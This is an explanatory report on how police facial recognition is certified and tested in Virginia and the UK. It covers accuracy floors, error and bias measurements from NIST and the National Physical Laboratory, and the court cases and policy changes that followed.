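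Each department had to keep a complete history of its users' searches and publish a report by 1 April every year. The report had to give the number of searches, leads, and cases closed because of a lead, along with demographic information about the people in the photographs and the name of the algorithm. But departments did not have to record whether a lead had identified the right person, so a department could have followed every reporting rule without knowing its own error rate.

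The act therefore set a performance standard for the software and process requirements for its users. It did not regulate how the software worked internally, and it set no minimum quality for the photographs that police submitted.

### Expiry in 2026 and the record before it

The legislature let the act expire on 1 July 2026, the date set in its final clause. By 17 July the Code of Virginia's section on campus police, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, had returned to its 2021 wording. Under that wording, a campus department may not buy or deploy facial recognition unless a statute that refers to the technology expressly authorises it. The 2022 act had replaced the same wording in the section on local police, so its expiry should have restored the 2021 rule there too.

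For the State Police, however, the expiry removed the 98 percent floor and the rules on use without bringing back a ban. The 2021 law applied to local departments, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*, and the 2022 act created the section on the State Police. In August 2026, the Code of Virginia still contained a general duty to report on surveillance technology, in *Surveillance technology reporting by state and local law-enforcement agencies and sheriff's departments*.

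As of August 2024, the state had approved 15 algorithms for police use under the law, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*. The legislature had asked the state's criminal justice agency to study departments' data and recommend improvements by November 2025. The resulting review, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), found that no department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. With no data to analyse, the agency made no recommendations.

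The agency then surveyed 199 local and campus departments and received 154 usable replies. Three departments said they had used facial recognition. Two had not reported it because the investigations were still open, which the law allowed, and the third did not know it had to report. The other 151 had not used it, and 132 of those had never considered it. They most often cited a lack of money or said the idea had not come up. Difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting guide accounted for only 8 of the 202 reasons they gave, but the survey did not offer the accuracy standard as a possible reason. One respondent called the legal requirements "a moving target" and did not want to spend public money on "unknown moves by the legislature". That worry was reasonable because the law had an expiry date.

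The Virginia State Police had facial recognition software but reported no searches for 2022, 2023 or 2024. They stopped using the product in March 2024 and had not adopted another by the time of their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026), which also lists zero searches. VPM News had reported that they had used facial recognition for more than a decade, so either their use had ended by 2022 or the two accounts conflict. VPM News also reported no known cases of Virginia police misidentifying a suspect with the technology. With so few searches on record, the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that the 98 percent rule protected anyone.

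Bristol began a programme under an order on 1 June 2025. If the restored 2021 rule applies to local police, Bristol would have needed a new statute to continue the programme after July 2026.

### Software that updates itself

In their annual report for 2022, the Virginia State Police identified their algorithm as RankOne-014, made by Rank One Computing and supplied through DataWorks Plus. They added that algorithms "are automatically updated during routine system maintenance". The system was running RankOne-015 by March 2024, when the State Police stopped using it, according to their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2024* (2025).

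This change may have been harmless, because NIST had published results for the new version by January 2024. But the State Police did not say whether the update or the test came first, and automatic updates are installed whether or not NIST has tested them. NIST accepts only one entry from each developer every four months, so a vendor that updates its product more often will ship some versions that NIST has not tested.

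The state approved particular versions of each algorithm. Its 2025 list includes corsight-000 and corsight-003 but no version between them. Under the directive, police were to confirm with the vendor that they were running an approved algorithm, which would catch an unapproved update only if someone asked and the vendor answered correctly. The act required assessments from vendors once a year, so a new version could go unexamined for months.

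Freezing the software would solve this problem, but newer versions are usually more accurate, and Grother advises agencies to upgrade regularly. Requiring a new test before every update may leave police using a worse version in the meantime, while certifying the vendor in general gives the regulator no evidence about the version in use. A department can also change its settings without changing the version number, such as by raising its threshold or asking for 50 candidates instead of 5, and the approval stays the same.

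The test cited in the State Police reports also did not match the task. For quality assurance, both the 2022 and 2024 reports link to NIST's one-to-one test, but the State Police would have used the software to search their mugshot database. NIST's one-to-one results apply to only some search algorithms, and the directive accepted those results regardless of how a product searches.

### Whether to set a passing score at all

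The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against government use of facial recognition, objects to any single passing score. Gerchick and Cagle (2024), in *There is No Such Thing as a Magic Number*, use a rule requiring a 98 percent true positive rate as their example. Police often ask for a long list of candidates, sometimes hundreds, and NIST can count a search as successful if the right person is anywhere on the list, even though an officer may then pick someone else.

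Virginia's directive partly avoided this problem by counting only the top candidate in search tests, but the problem remained in practice because an approved system could still give an officer a long list of candidates.

Their second objection, which applies directly to Virginia's rule, is that an algorithm can find 98 percent of true matches overall and still produce far more false positives for some groups than for others. They cite an NEC product that exceeded 98 percent in some NIST tests. In other tests, its false positive rate for Black men was more than three times the rate for white men at various thresholds. This is good evidence that a high true positive rate does not guarantee equal treatment. It does not show that high accuracy and equal treatment are incompatible, since NIST's 2019 study found search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

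Gerchick and Cagle also argue that no laboratory can reproduce a particular department's database, its worst photographs or the judgement of its officers. They add that a good score may do harm by making officers trust a match more. They cite the case of Nijeer Parks, a Black man. New Jersey police relied on a face match despite evidence that cleared him, wrongly arrested him and jailed him for ten days. Gerchick and Cagle also object that a perfectly accurate system would let a government follow people to protests or to the doctor, a problem that a better test would not solve. The ACLU wants a federal moratorium on use by police and immigration agencies.

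In 2023, California considered a bill, AB 642, that would have required a score of 98 percent on at least two relevant datasets, according to the California Globe's *Facial Recognition Legislation in California*. The bill did not pass, according to *Stop this dangerous bill that would normalize face surveillance in California* by EFF, a digital rights group that campaigned against it.

The Policing Project, which advises legislators on rules for police, agrees with much of the ACLU's criticism but would keep the score requirement. Its *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical* proposes using NIST's results as a minimum standard. Agencies could buy only from vendors that had shown high accuracy across the relevant demographic groups, and two further kinds of test would follow.

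The first is a scenario test, in which a laboratory recruits volunteers and tests the whole system in a simulation of real use. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security sponsored one on travellers wearing face masks, and the software made more mistakes, on average, with darker-skinned people. The second is an operational test, which examines an agency's own system, including its database, settings and reviewers, using the photographs the agency actually searches.

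The Policing Project disagrees with some supporters of police use who say NIST's tests are enough if an officer checks the results. It reports that even the best algorithm makes seven times as many errors on photographs of roughly webcam quality as on high-quality ones. It adds that reviewers are poor at matching strangers' faces and may trust a computer's suggestion too readily, so only testing them together with the software can show whether they improve the results.

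The ACLU's criticism is weaker against using a test score as a minimum requirement than against using it as a certificate. A product that fails on good photographs is unlikely to succeed on bad ones, so excluding it is sensible even if passing proves little. But Virginia set no limit on false positives in its search tests and did not also require an operational test. The Policing Project concedes that no standard, expert-developed protocol for operational testing exists yet.

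### Testing software where police use it

*Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2021) outlines what such a protocol might contain. It starts from two reasons why a laboratory score may not hold in use. One is domain shift, a difference between the images used to develop and test the software and the images a user has. A network learns patterns from one kind of picture, and those patterns may not apply to another.

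Institutional shift is a difference in how organisations use the output, even when the software and the images are identical. Amazon recommended that police using its face recognition service accept only matches with at least 99 percent confidence, but one sheriff's office said it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. That office would probably have had quite different results from a department that followed the advice.

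To deal with domain shift, Ho and colleagues want vendors and outside testers to publish their training and test images, so that a buyer can compare them with its own. If privacy or trade secrets prevent this, they suggest releasing a large random sample. The vendor would first publish a hash of every image, a code that identifies the image without revealing it. The buyer would then choose hashes at random, and the vendor would have to show the matching images, so it could not select flattering ones.

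The proposal has a cost where test images are concerned, because publishing NIST's secret photographs would make its scores easier to game.

A buyer cannot learn how often the software will be wrong by comparing images, so the next step is to test it directly. Vendors would let users upload photographs of people whose identities the users already know, and users would set a minimum result before putting the system into service. A Virginia department could have collected old camera stills from cases where other evidence had established who was pictured, then used the software version it planned to deploy to search the mugshot database for those people. To measure false positives, it would also have needed stills of people who were not in the database.

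Ho and colleagues treat every change to the model, its training data or its settings as a new release. The vendor would describe the change in release notes, and the user might then have to test and certify the system again. This addresses automatic updates more completely than Virginia's yearly assessments do, because a software change triggers the check. It works only if the vendor discloses the change, and frequent updates would make it expensive.

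Measuring institutional shift requires tests on people. Arrests and convictions are poor measures of success for comparing investigations with and without facial recognition, since police bias or misplaced trust in the software can increase both. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest smaller randomised tests of individual decisions. One would tell some reviewers, but not others, that software had chosen the candidates in a line-up. If the reviewers who knew were more willing to declare a match, they were probably relying on the software too much. Another would shuffle the confidence scores to see whether reviewers pay proper attention to them. Shuffling scores in a live investigation could mislead officers about a real suspect, so it would be safer to start with solved cases.

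These tests would extend a performance standard from the software to the people who use it. Virginia instead relied on process requirements for those people, such as confirmation by a second examiner. That may well be a good rule, but the state had no measurements to show whether a second examiner catches mistakes or simply agrees with the first. Ho and colleagues argue that measuring the combined performance of people and software would encourage good practice without requiring a regulator to prescribe it.

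They see procurement as the best place to apply pressure, because a government can refuse to sign a large contract until the vendor has passed a test on the government's own images. Many of Virginia's departments would struggle to do this alone. Of the 19 that had considered facial recognition and rejected it, 13 said they could not afford it. The Policing Project recommends that a single state or federal agency run the expensive scenario tests for everyone. Virginia's purchasing office already approved software for every department in the state, but based its approvals on NIST's scores.

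## Live facial recognition in South Wales and London

Virginia's rule dealt with software that searches for one person at a time, but police in Britain also use facial recognition live, checking every face that passes a camera. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were doing so, according to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. No statute deals specifically with the practice, so the rules on what a force must show before it scans a crowd have come gradually from judges, police policies and a national laboratory.

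The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how police use live facial recognition. Officers compile a watchlist of photographs, mostly custody pictures, of people they want to find. Cameras on a van or pole then film the street, and the software compares every face with the watchlist. If a similarity score exceeds the match threshold, the software alerts an operator, a police officer who compares the two pictures. If the operator thinks they show the same person, officers nearby may stop that person, and may go on to search or arrest them. If there is no match, the system immediately deletes the biometric template it made from the face.

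Unlike a search of stored photographs, live facial recognition needs a match threshold above zero, because otherwise every passer-by would set off an alert. South Wales Police used live recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, the vast majority belonging to people of no interest to the police.

### What the Court of Appeal required in 2020

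Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had filmed him twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He challenged both uses and the continuing trial of the technology. A lower court dismissed his claim, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of its five grounds.

One successful ground concerned privacy. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", and the judges found the rules in South Wales too loose because they left individual officers too much freedom to decide who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. One watchlist category, people about whom the police wanted intelligence, could have covered almost anyone. The force's data protection assessment also failed, because it had assumed that the force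 was complying with privacy rights.

The judges rejected the argument that the intrusion was disproportionate. They considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and held that it carried no more weight even though the cameras had also scanned many other people. They also rejected a complaint about a data protection policy document, partly because both deployments took place before the law required one.

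The last successful ground is the most relevant to certification. The Equality Act 2010 obliges public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, which the court described as "a duty of process and not outcome". Bridges complained that the force had never found out whether the software was biased. He did not claim that it was, and the court had no evidence that it was. The lower court had counted this lack of evidence against him, but the Court of Appeal thought that put "the cart before the horse", since the duty is meant to make authorities look for such evidence.

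The force pointed to the operator's check, but the judges replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying strangers. A police constable, Dominic Edgell, had also reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias. About 98 percent of both the true and the false alerts were for people he classed as "white north European". But nobody knew who had walked past without setting off an alert, because the system had deleted that data to protect privacy, and the data would have settled whether the software was biased. If other groups made up 10 percent of the crowd and only 1.5 percent of the false alerts, the software was misidentifying them less often than white north Europeans, but if they made up only 0.5 percent of the crowd, it was misidentifying them more often.

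The force also relied on its supplier. Paul Roberts, who ran facial recognition products at a subsidiary of NEC, said the company had trained its NeoFace software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He said the exact make-up of the training data was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist whose evidence Bridges relied on, replied that this description was not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not decide between the two experts. They accepted that NEC's secrecy "may be understandable", but held that it did not excuse the police, because they cannot delegate the equality duty.

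The court therefore required the police to investigate whether the software was biased, but it did not require a particular test result or access to the software's internals. It criticised the force for never trying to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias. It set no limit on how far error rates could differ between groups, and an authority that has considered the question rigorously may decide for itself how much weight to give the answer. Other parts of the Equality Act forbid discrimination itself, but Bridges had not sued under them. The duty concerns process, although a force can hardly meet it without some evidence about the software's results or its training. The court declared the past use unlawful but did not order the force to stop.

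Independent verification could start with the training data. The British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, has audited Corsight, another supplier of live facial recognition software. Such an audit lets an outsider examine a vendor's data confidentially, and could answer Jain's question about how many men, women and people of different races a training set contains. However, the police and the public would have to trust the auditor's conclusion, and someone would still have to measure the errors, because a balanced training set does not guarantee equal error rates.

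### The test of NeoFace

In 2021 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, obtained government funding for such a measurement. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, carried it out for the London and South Wales forces. Mansfield (2023) reports the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*.

The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers, mostly through agencies that supply acting extras. The rest included police cadets as young as 12. In July and August 2022, the volunteers mingled with the crowds at five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Each wore a barcoded badge, which staff scanned after every walk past the cameras, so the researchers knew who had passed and when. None of the volunteers was on the police's own watchlist.

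The researchers later replayed the video through NeoFace using their own watchlists. To count false matches, they used about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and White groups. To count missed matches, they added photographs of the volunteers. Each error rate came from about 4,000 walks. The police had never used a watchlist of more than 10,000 photographs, but the researchers chose a larger one because it produces more false matches to study. Mansfield then scaled the results down in proportion, so a rate of 0.30 percent with 178,000 photographs became about 0.017 percent (0.30 ÷ 17.8) with 10,000.

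| Match threshold | People on the watchlist found | False positive rate, scaled to 10,000 photographs | Volunteers falsely matched: Asian / Black / White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | under 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.017% | 4 / 3 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

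The second row for 0.60 shows the effect of loosening a separate setting, face detection. The software compared more of the faces in the video, including poorer images. It found more of the people on the watchlist but also made more false matches. If a regulator fixed only the match threshold, the police could still change both error rates by adjusting face detection.

At its default setting of 0.60, the software found 89 percent of the people it should have found and wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. In earlier trials by the Metropolitan Police, with smaller watchlists, it found about 72 percent and wrongly matched one passer-by in 1,000.

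This test was closer to police work than NIST's tests because the crowds, sunglasses and awkward angles were real. It was easier than ordinary use in one respect, since the volunteers' watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old, while a custody picture may be years old. All five days of testing were sunny. The test also did not include an operator, so it could not measure how many false alerts a person would have caught.

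### What seven false matches can show

Black volunteers made 29 percent of the walks. At a threshold of 0.58 they were 11 of the 15 people the software falsely matched, and at 0.56 they were 22 of 33. Mansfield judged this imbalance statistically significant. At 0.60 the software falsely matched only seven people, and he found no significant difference between groups. He recommended that police use a threshold of 0.60 or higher where possible. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, he later told a parliamentary committee that the system showed bias at "low and easy thresholds" but that he believed the police did not use them.

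By the usual convention, a difference between groups is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. If the difference is not significant, the groups may face the same risk, or the test may have recorded too few errors to reveal a difference. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports that Pete Fussey, a professor who has studied police use of the technology, objected that the Metropolitan Police were drawing firm conclusions from "just seven false matches".

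Of the seven, four were Asian, three were Black and none were White, although White volunteers made 45 percent of the walks. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance that all seven would come from the other two groups would be 0.55^7, or about 1.5 percent. This calculation exaggerates the evidence for bias because it tests the most striking pattern in the result, chosen after the fact. But it shows that the data are a poor basis for concluding that the groups faced equal risk.

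Mansfield's other figures support the same conclusion. Using still photographs of the same volunteers, he estimated false positive rates for a typical London watchlist at a threshold of 0.60. The rates were roughly one in 4,300 for Black men, one in 4,700 for Black women and one in 4,600 for Asian men, but less than one in 10,000 for White people and Asian women. These estimates also come from a handful of people. Still, the software gives the same pair of faces the same score whatever threshold the police set, so the pattern that is clear at 0.56 may well continue at 0.60, where errors are too rare to measure it.

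A threshold of 0.60 makes false alerts rare for everyone, and this is the better argument for using it. A force could reasonably accept an uncertain difference between two very small risks, but it would be judging how much harm is tolerable, which cannot be determined by a significance test.

The laboratory's definition of fairness is also weak because it counts a system as "equitable" if the difference between groups is not statistically significant. A smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference, so a vendor would have a better chance of passing with 40 volunteers than with 400. At 0.60, the software found Black women on the watchlist 83 percent of the time and everyone else 90 percent. The system passed because the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 5.1 percent, just above the 5 percent cut-off. A stricter certifier would first decide how large a difference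 it could accept, and then require a test big enough to rule out anything larger.

Others who repeated the result tended to drop its caveats. The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, says that at some settings the differences between groups have no "statistical significance". POST's briefing says the laboratory found "no difference in performance between different population groups", a claim the data do not support.

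In 2026 the National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software on the same volunteers and video. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the system as equitable at a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale, where the software falsely matched only three volunteers. At 50, the difference between groups was significant, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable. Reusing the recordings makes the two products easier to compare but does not enlarge the sample.

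### Errors per face and errors per alert

Police records cover far more people than any test with volunteers. In 2024–25, the Metropolitan Police's live systems produced 2,077 alerts, of which the force counted 2,067 as correct, according to POST. The alerts led to 962 arrests. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003 percent, or about one in 330,000 faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the same ten errors come to about one in 208, a rate some 1,600 times higher.

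In 2019 the same distinction caused a public dispute. The Metropolitan Police put their error rate at 0.1 percent, while University of Essex researchers put it at 81 percent. According to the privacy advocate Paul Bischoff, quoted by the technology news site Verdict, the police had divided the number of false matches by the number of people scanned, while the researchers had divided it by the number of matches the system reported.

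An invented example shows how much the error rate per face can differ from the error rate per alert. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, 20 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000 photographs, and the software performs as it did in the laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.60. It finds about 18 of the 20 and wrongly matches about 17 of the others. The error rate per face is 0.017 percent, yet nearly half of the alerts are wrong. If 200 of the people were on the watchlist, the software would make about the same number of false matches but find about 178 wanted people, and only 9 percent of alerts would be wrong. The error rate per alert therefore depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd as well as on the software.

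Someone walking to work may want to know the false alert rate per face, which is the chance that a scan of their face produces a false alert. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the rate per alert, which is the share of alerts that are wrong. Both rates were low in the 2024–25 figures, and the rate per alert was much lower than in Edgell's South Wales sample, where 208 of 290 alerts were false.

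London had fewer false alerts than the laboratory's test would have predicted. At one false match in 6,000, the roughly 3.3 million scans implied by POST's figures would have produced more than 500 false alerts rather than ten. The force may have used smaller watchlists or stricter settings, or left out alerts that the operator dismissed. The system may also have counted some people more than once. POST does not explain the difference, so its figures do not show how much of the improvement is due to the software.

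Neither rate includes the wanted people who walked past unnoticed. The police cannot count them, because they do not know who was in the crowd. The alert figures also do not show whether errors fell more heavily on one group, and ten false alerts would be too few to determine this.

### Gaps in the field trials

Tests on real streets could fill some of these gaps, but the early European ones did not. In *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, Yeung and Li examine police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports that the trials produced no clear evidence of the technology's benefits and did not assess its full social effects. A count of arrests, for example, does not show how many the police would have made anyway, or whether anyone avoided an area because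 of the cameras.

Yeung and Li also point out that a trial on a real crowd can harm people, since a false alert may lead the police to stop someone who never agreed to take part. They want clear principles requiring such trials to produce sound evidence and comply with the law and ethical standards.

For a later test, Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge researchers, who had 188 actors walk past working cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the system identified only about half of the people on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than other participants. False matches were very rare, but four of the six people it misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of all participants.

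Wilding and Booth do not name the software, but the laboratory result they cite matches Corsight's. If the software was Corsight's, it found about 89 percent of people in the laboratory's replayed video and about half in Chelmsford. Different settings or camera positions may explain much of this gap. Essex Police paused its use, worked with the supplier and sought a further academic assessment. It then revised its procedures and said it was confident it could resume.

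Evidence of benefit is still weak. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in about six months. It adds that crime in the area fell 10.5 percent from the previous year. It gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes.

### The Thompson ruling and the November 2026 plan

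The next major court case concerned police discretion, while researchers debated accuracy. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* reports that the software mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on a watchlist, and that police stopped him in central London. The operator's check did not prevent the mistake. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy. They argued that it left officers too free to decide when, where and against whom to use the technology, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

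On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the challenge and found the policy compatible with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. The judges considered the policy rather than the facts of Thompson's stop, according to Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute*. They said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The ruling is therefore evidence that the police had written clearer rules than those in Bridges, but the court did not find that the software treats racial groups equally. Starkey's (2026) *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* reported on the day of the judgment that the claimants planned to appeal.

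On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would replace the existing "patchwork" of rules with specific laws. The Home Office's plan has four main parts for the police:

- Independent testers must check the technology for bias by age, gender and race.
- A new watchdog will advise on standards and scrutinise forces. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.
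- A legal code of practice will set rules for every force.
- A specific law will require use to be proportionate and led by intelligence, so that police use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present.

The limit on deployment is a process requirement. It resembles a suggestion by the Court of Appeal in Bridges, where the judges noted that South Wales's rules did not confine the cameras to places where officers had reasonable grounds to expect someone on the watchlist. The code of practice will probably contain mostly process requirements too, although it could also limit errors. The watchdog would enforce whichever kind of rule the government chose. The announcement does not address how the software computes a match.

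Only the bias tests concern results, and the announcement does not specify what result a system must achieve. If the law only requires someone to run a test, it will be a process requirement much like the equality duty in Bridges. It will become a performance standard only if the government limits the difference between groups and specifies the threshold and sample size for measuring it.

According to the National Physical Laboratory, guidance from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police, suggests keeping the overall false positive rate below one in 1,000 in most operations. If 30,000 people walked past the cameras in a day, a system could produce 29 false alerts and still be within that limit.

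## The match threshold on the UK Police National Database

All British police forces can also search stored photographs through the same national system. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the system's software was more likely to suggest the wrong person for some groups than for others. They raised the match threshold, which reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because searches were producing too few results.

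The Police National Database holds records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and from several other agencies. The government set it up after an inquiry into the 2002 murder of two schoolgirls in Soham, and it went live in 2011. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police can search its roughly 19 million custody photographs and run around 25,000 searches a month. The probe image, which is the picture police want to match, usually comes from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell camera or social media. The software lists the custody photographs most similar to the probe image, provided they score above the threshold. A trained operator compares the faces and passes any match to an investigating officer, who should review it again and look for other evidence before acting.

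### The raised threshold and its reversal

The Home Office bought the search software from Cognitec and upgraded it in 2021. In tests the next year, the new version returned seven times as many correct matches. It also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups. These results appear in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a December 2025 investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The investigation draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces.

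In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned independent tests from the National Physical Laboratory. It received draft findings of a potential bias in March 2024, but its ministers first heard of them in October, according to *Police*, a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs had heard in September. The software was more likely to suggest incorrect matches when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under.

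The council ordered a higher threshold, which made the bias much smaller, according to its documents. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

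The complaint deserves some weight because a threshold that hides the right person may leave a serious crime unsolved. Investigators want a list of possible matches as a starting point, and many American investigators use no threshold. But the fall from 56 to 14 percent includes both right and wrong suggestions. To judge how much the higher threshold hurt investigations, the council would have needed to know how many of the lost suggestions were correct.

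Scottish figures suggest that the higher threshold mainly removed useless suggestions. In 2023–24 Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches on the same database and obtained 57 positive matches or leads, or 1.5 percent, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. If other forces had a similar success rate, nearly all of the 56 searches in every 100 that returned suggestions produced no useful lead. The higher threshold may still have removed many of the few good suggestions, because a correct match from a poor CCTV image can have a low score. The police could have investigated this by rerunning solved cases at both thresholds.

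In Bridges, the Court of Appeal had faulted South Wales Police for never finding out whether its software was biased. With the Police National Database, the police did find out, but the equality duty left them to decide how much weight to give the bias, and no statute set a maximum for false positives or for the difference between groups. Pete Fussey, who had also criticised the Metropolitan Police's claims about live recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to withstand legal scrutiny.

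The public learned of the test 21 months after the Home Office received the draft findings. The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. During those 21 months, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation in which they had a suitable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

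The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. APCC (2025), the association of the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, knew of no one the bias had harmed, but said this was "more by luck than design".

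### The test of the Cognitec software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which reused photographs of 401 volunteers from the laboratory's NeoFace study. For the database, the laboratory again used about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, balanced by sex and ethnic group, and added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer. It searched this database with 3,513 other photographs of the volunteers, including selfies and phone pictures. To count false positives, it ran another 3,914 searches, each time removing the volunteer's own photograph from the database so that anyone the software returned was someone else.

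| | No threshold | Threshold of 0.8 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Searches for people in the database that found them** | 99.9% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| Asian / Black / White | almost identical | 99.4% / 99.2% / 98.7% | 97.9% / 86.9% / 91.3% |
| **Searches for people not in the database that returned someone** | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Asian / Black / White | 100% each | 4.0% / 5.5% / 0.04% | 0% each |
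| Women / men | 100% each | 3.8% / 1.5% | 0% each |
| Black women / Black men | 100% each | 9.9% / 0.4% | 0% each |
| Aged 21–29 / aged 42–76 | 100% each | 5.2% / 0.1% | 0% each |

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It ranked them second in two others and could not process the remaining photograph. A threshold of 0.9 removed every false positive but missed about one person in 12. The software missed the right person in 13 percent of searches for Black volunteers, 9 percent for White volunteers and 2 percent for Asian volunteers. At 0.8 it missed few people in any group, but false positives varied widely between ethnic groups. The laboratory found the differences in misses at 0.9 and in false positives at 0.8 statistically significant.

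Wilding and Boffey report that, at certain settings, the software produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for White women, which matches the rates of 9.9 and 0.1 percent at a threshold of 0.8. There is little doubt that the rate was higher for Black women, but the multiple is imprecise. Each volunteer appeared in about ten of these searches, so the 0.1 percent for White women probably represents a single false positive, compared with nearly 60 for Black women. One more false positive for a White woman would have halved the ratio.

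The table also shows a weakness in judging fairness by ratios alone. With no threshold, every group has a false positive rate of 100 percent, so the ratio between groups is 1 and the system would satisfy a rule that limited only that ratio.

The laboratory points out that a false positive can make a suspect of someone whose custody photograph is in the database, but does not directly affect the unknown person in the probe image. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if the people in the probe images matched national arrest figures.

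| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates, no threshold | Share of top false candidates, threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |

The threshold cut the share of searches that returned a false candidate from 100 percent to 13 percent, but it made the mix of false candidates more uneven. Part of the gap between arrests and candidates arises because White men made up only a sixth of the photographs in the test's database. The real database probably contains a larger share of White men, so more of the false candidates for a White man's photograph would also be White men.

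These searches were much easier than most police searches. Every face was in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none of the pictures came from CCTV. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, which makes lookalikes more likely. The laboratory did not test whether operators would have rejected the false candidates.

### Applying a 98 percent floor

Virginia's law required police software to find at least 98 percent of true matches. The laboratory's results show which settings of the Cognitec software would have met that standard.

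| Threshold | People in the database found | Meets 98 percent? | False positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | Yes | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | Yes | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | Yes | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | No | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
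| 0.90 | 91.9% | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The software meets this floor at every setting with a substantial false positive rate and fails at the two where false positives were rare or absent. At a threshold of 0.70 it passes easily, even though it returned a stranger in nearly three-quarters of the searches for Black women who were not in the database. If the police chiefs' higher threshold was 0.85 or more, a regulator enforcing this floor would have had to reject that increase and accept its reversal. Virginia's purchasing office judged search software with the threshold at zero, so neither change would have affected the result under its version of the rule.

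A limit on false positives would have made the trade-off visible. No threshold in the table both finds 98 percent of people and keeps false positives below 1 percent. A setting between 0.80 and 0.85 might do both, at least on photographs this clear.

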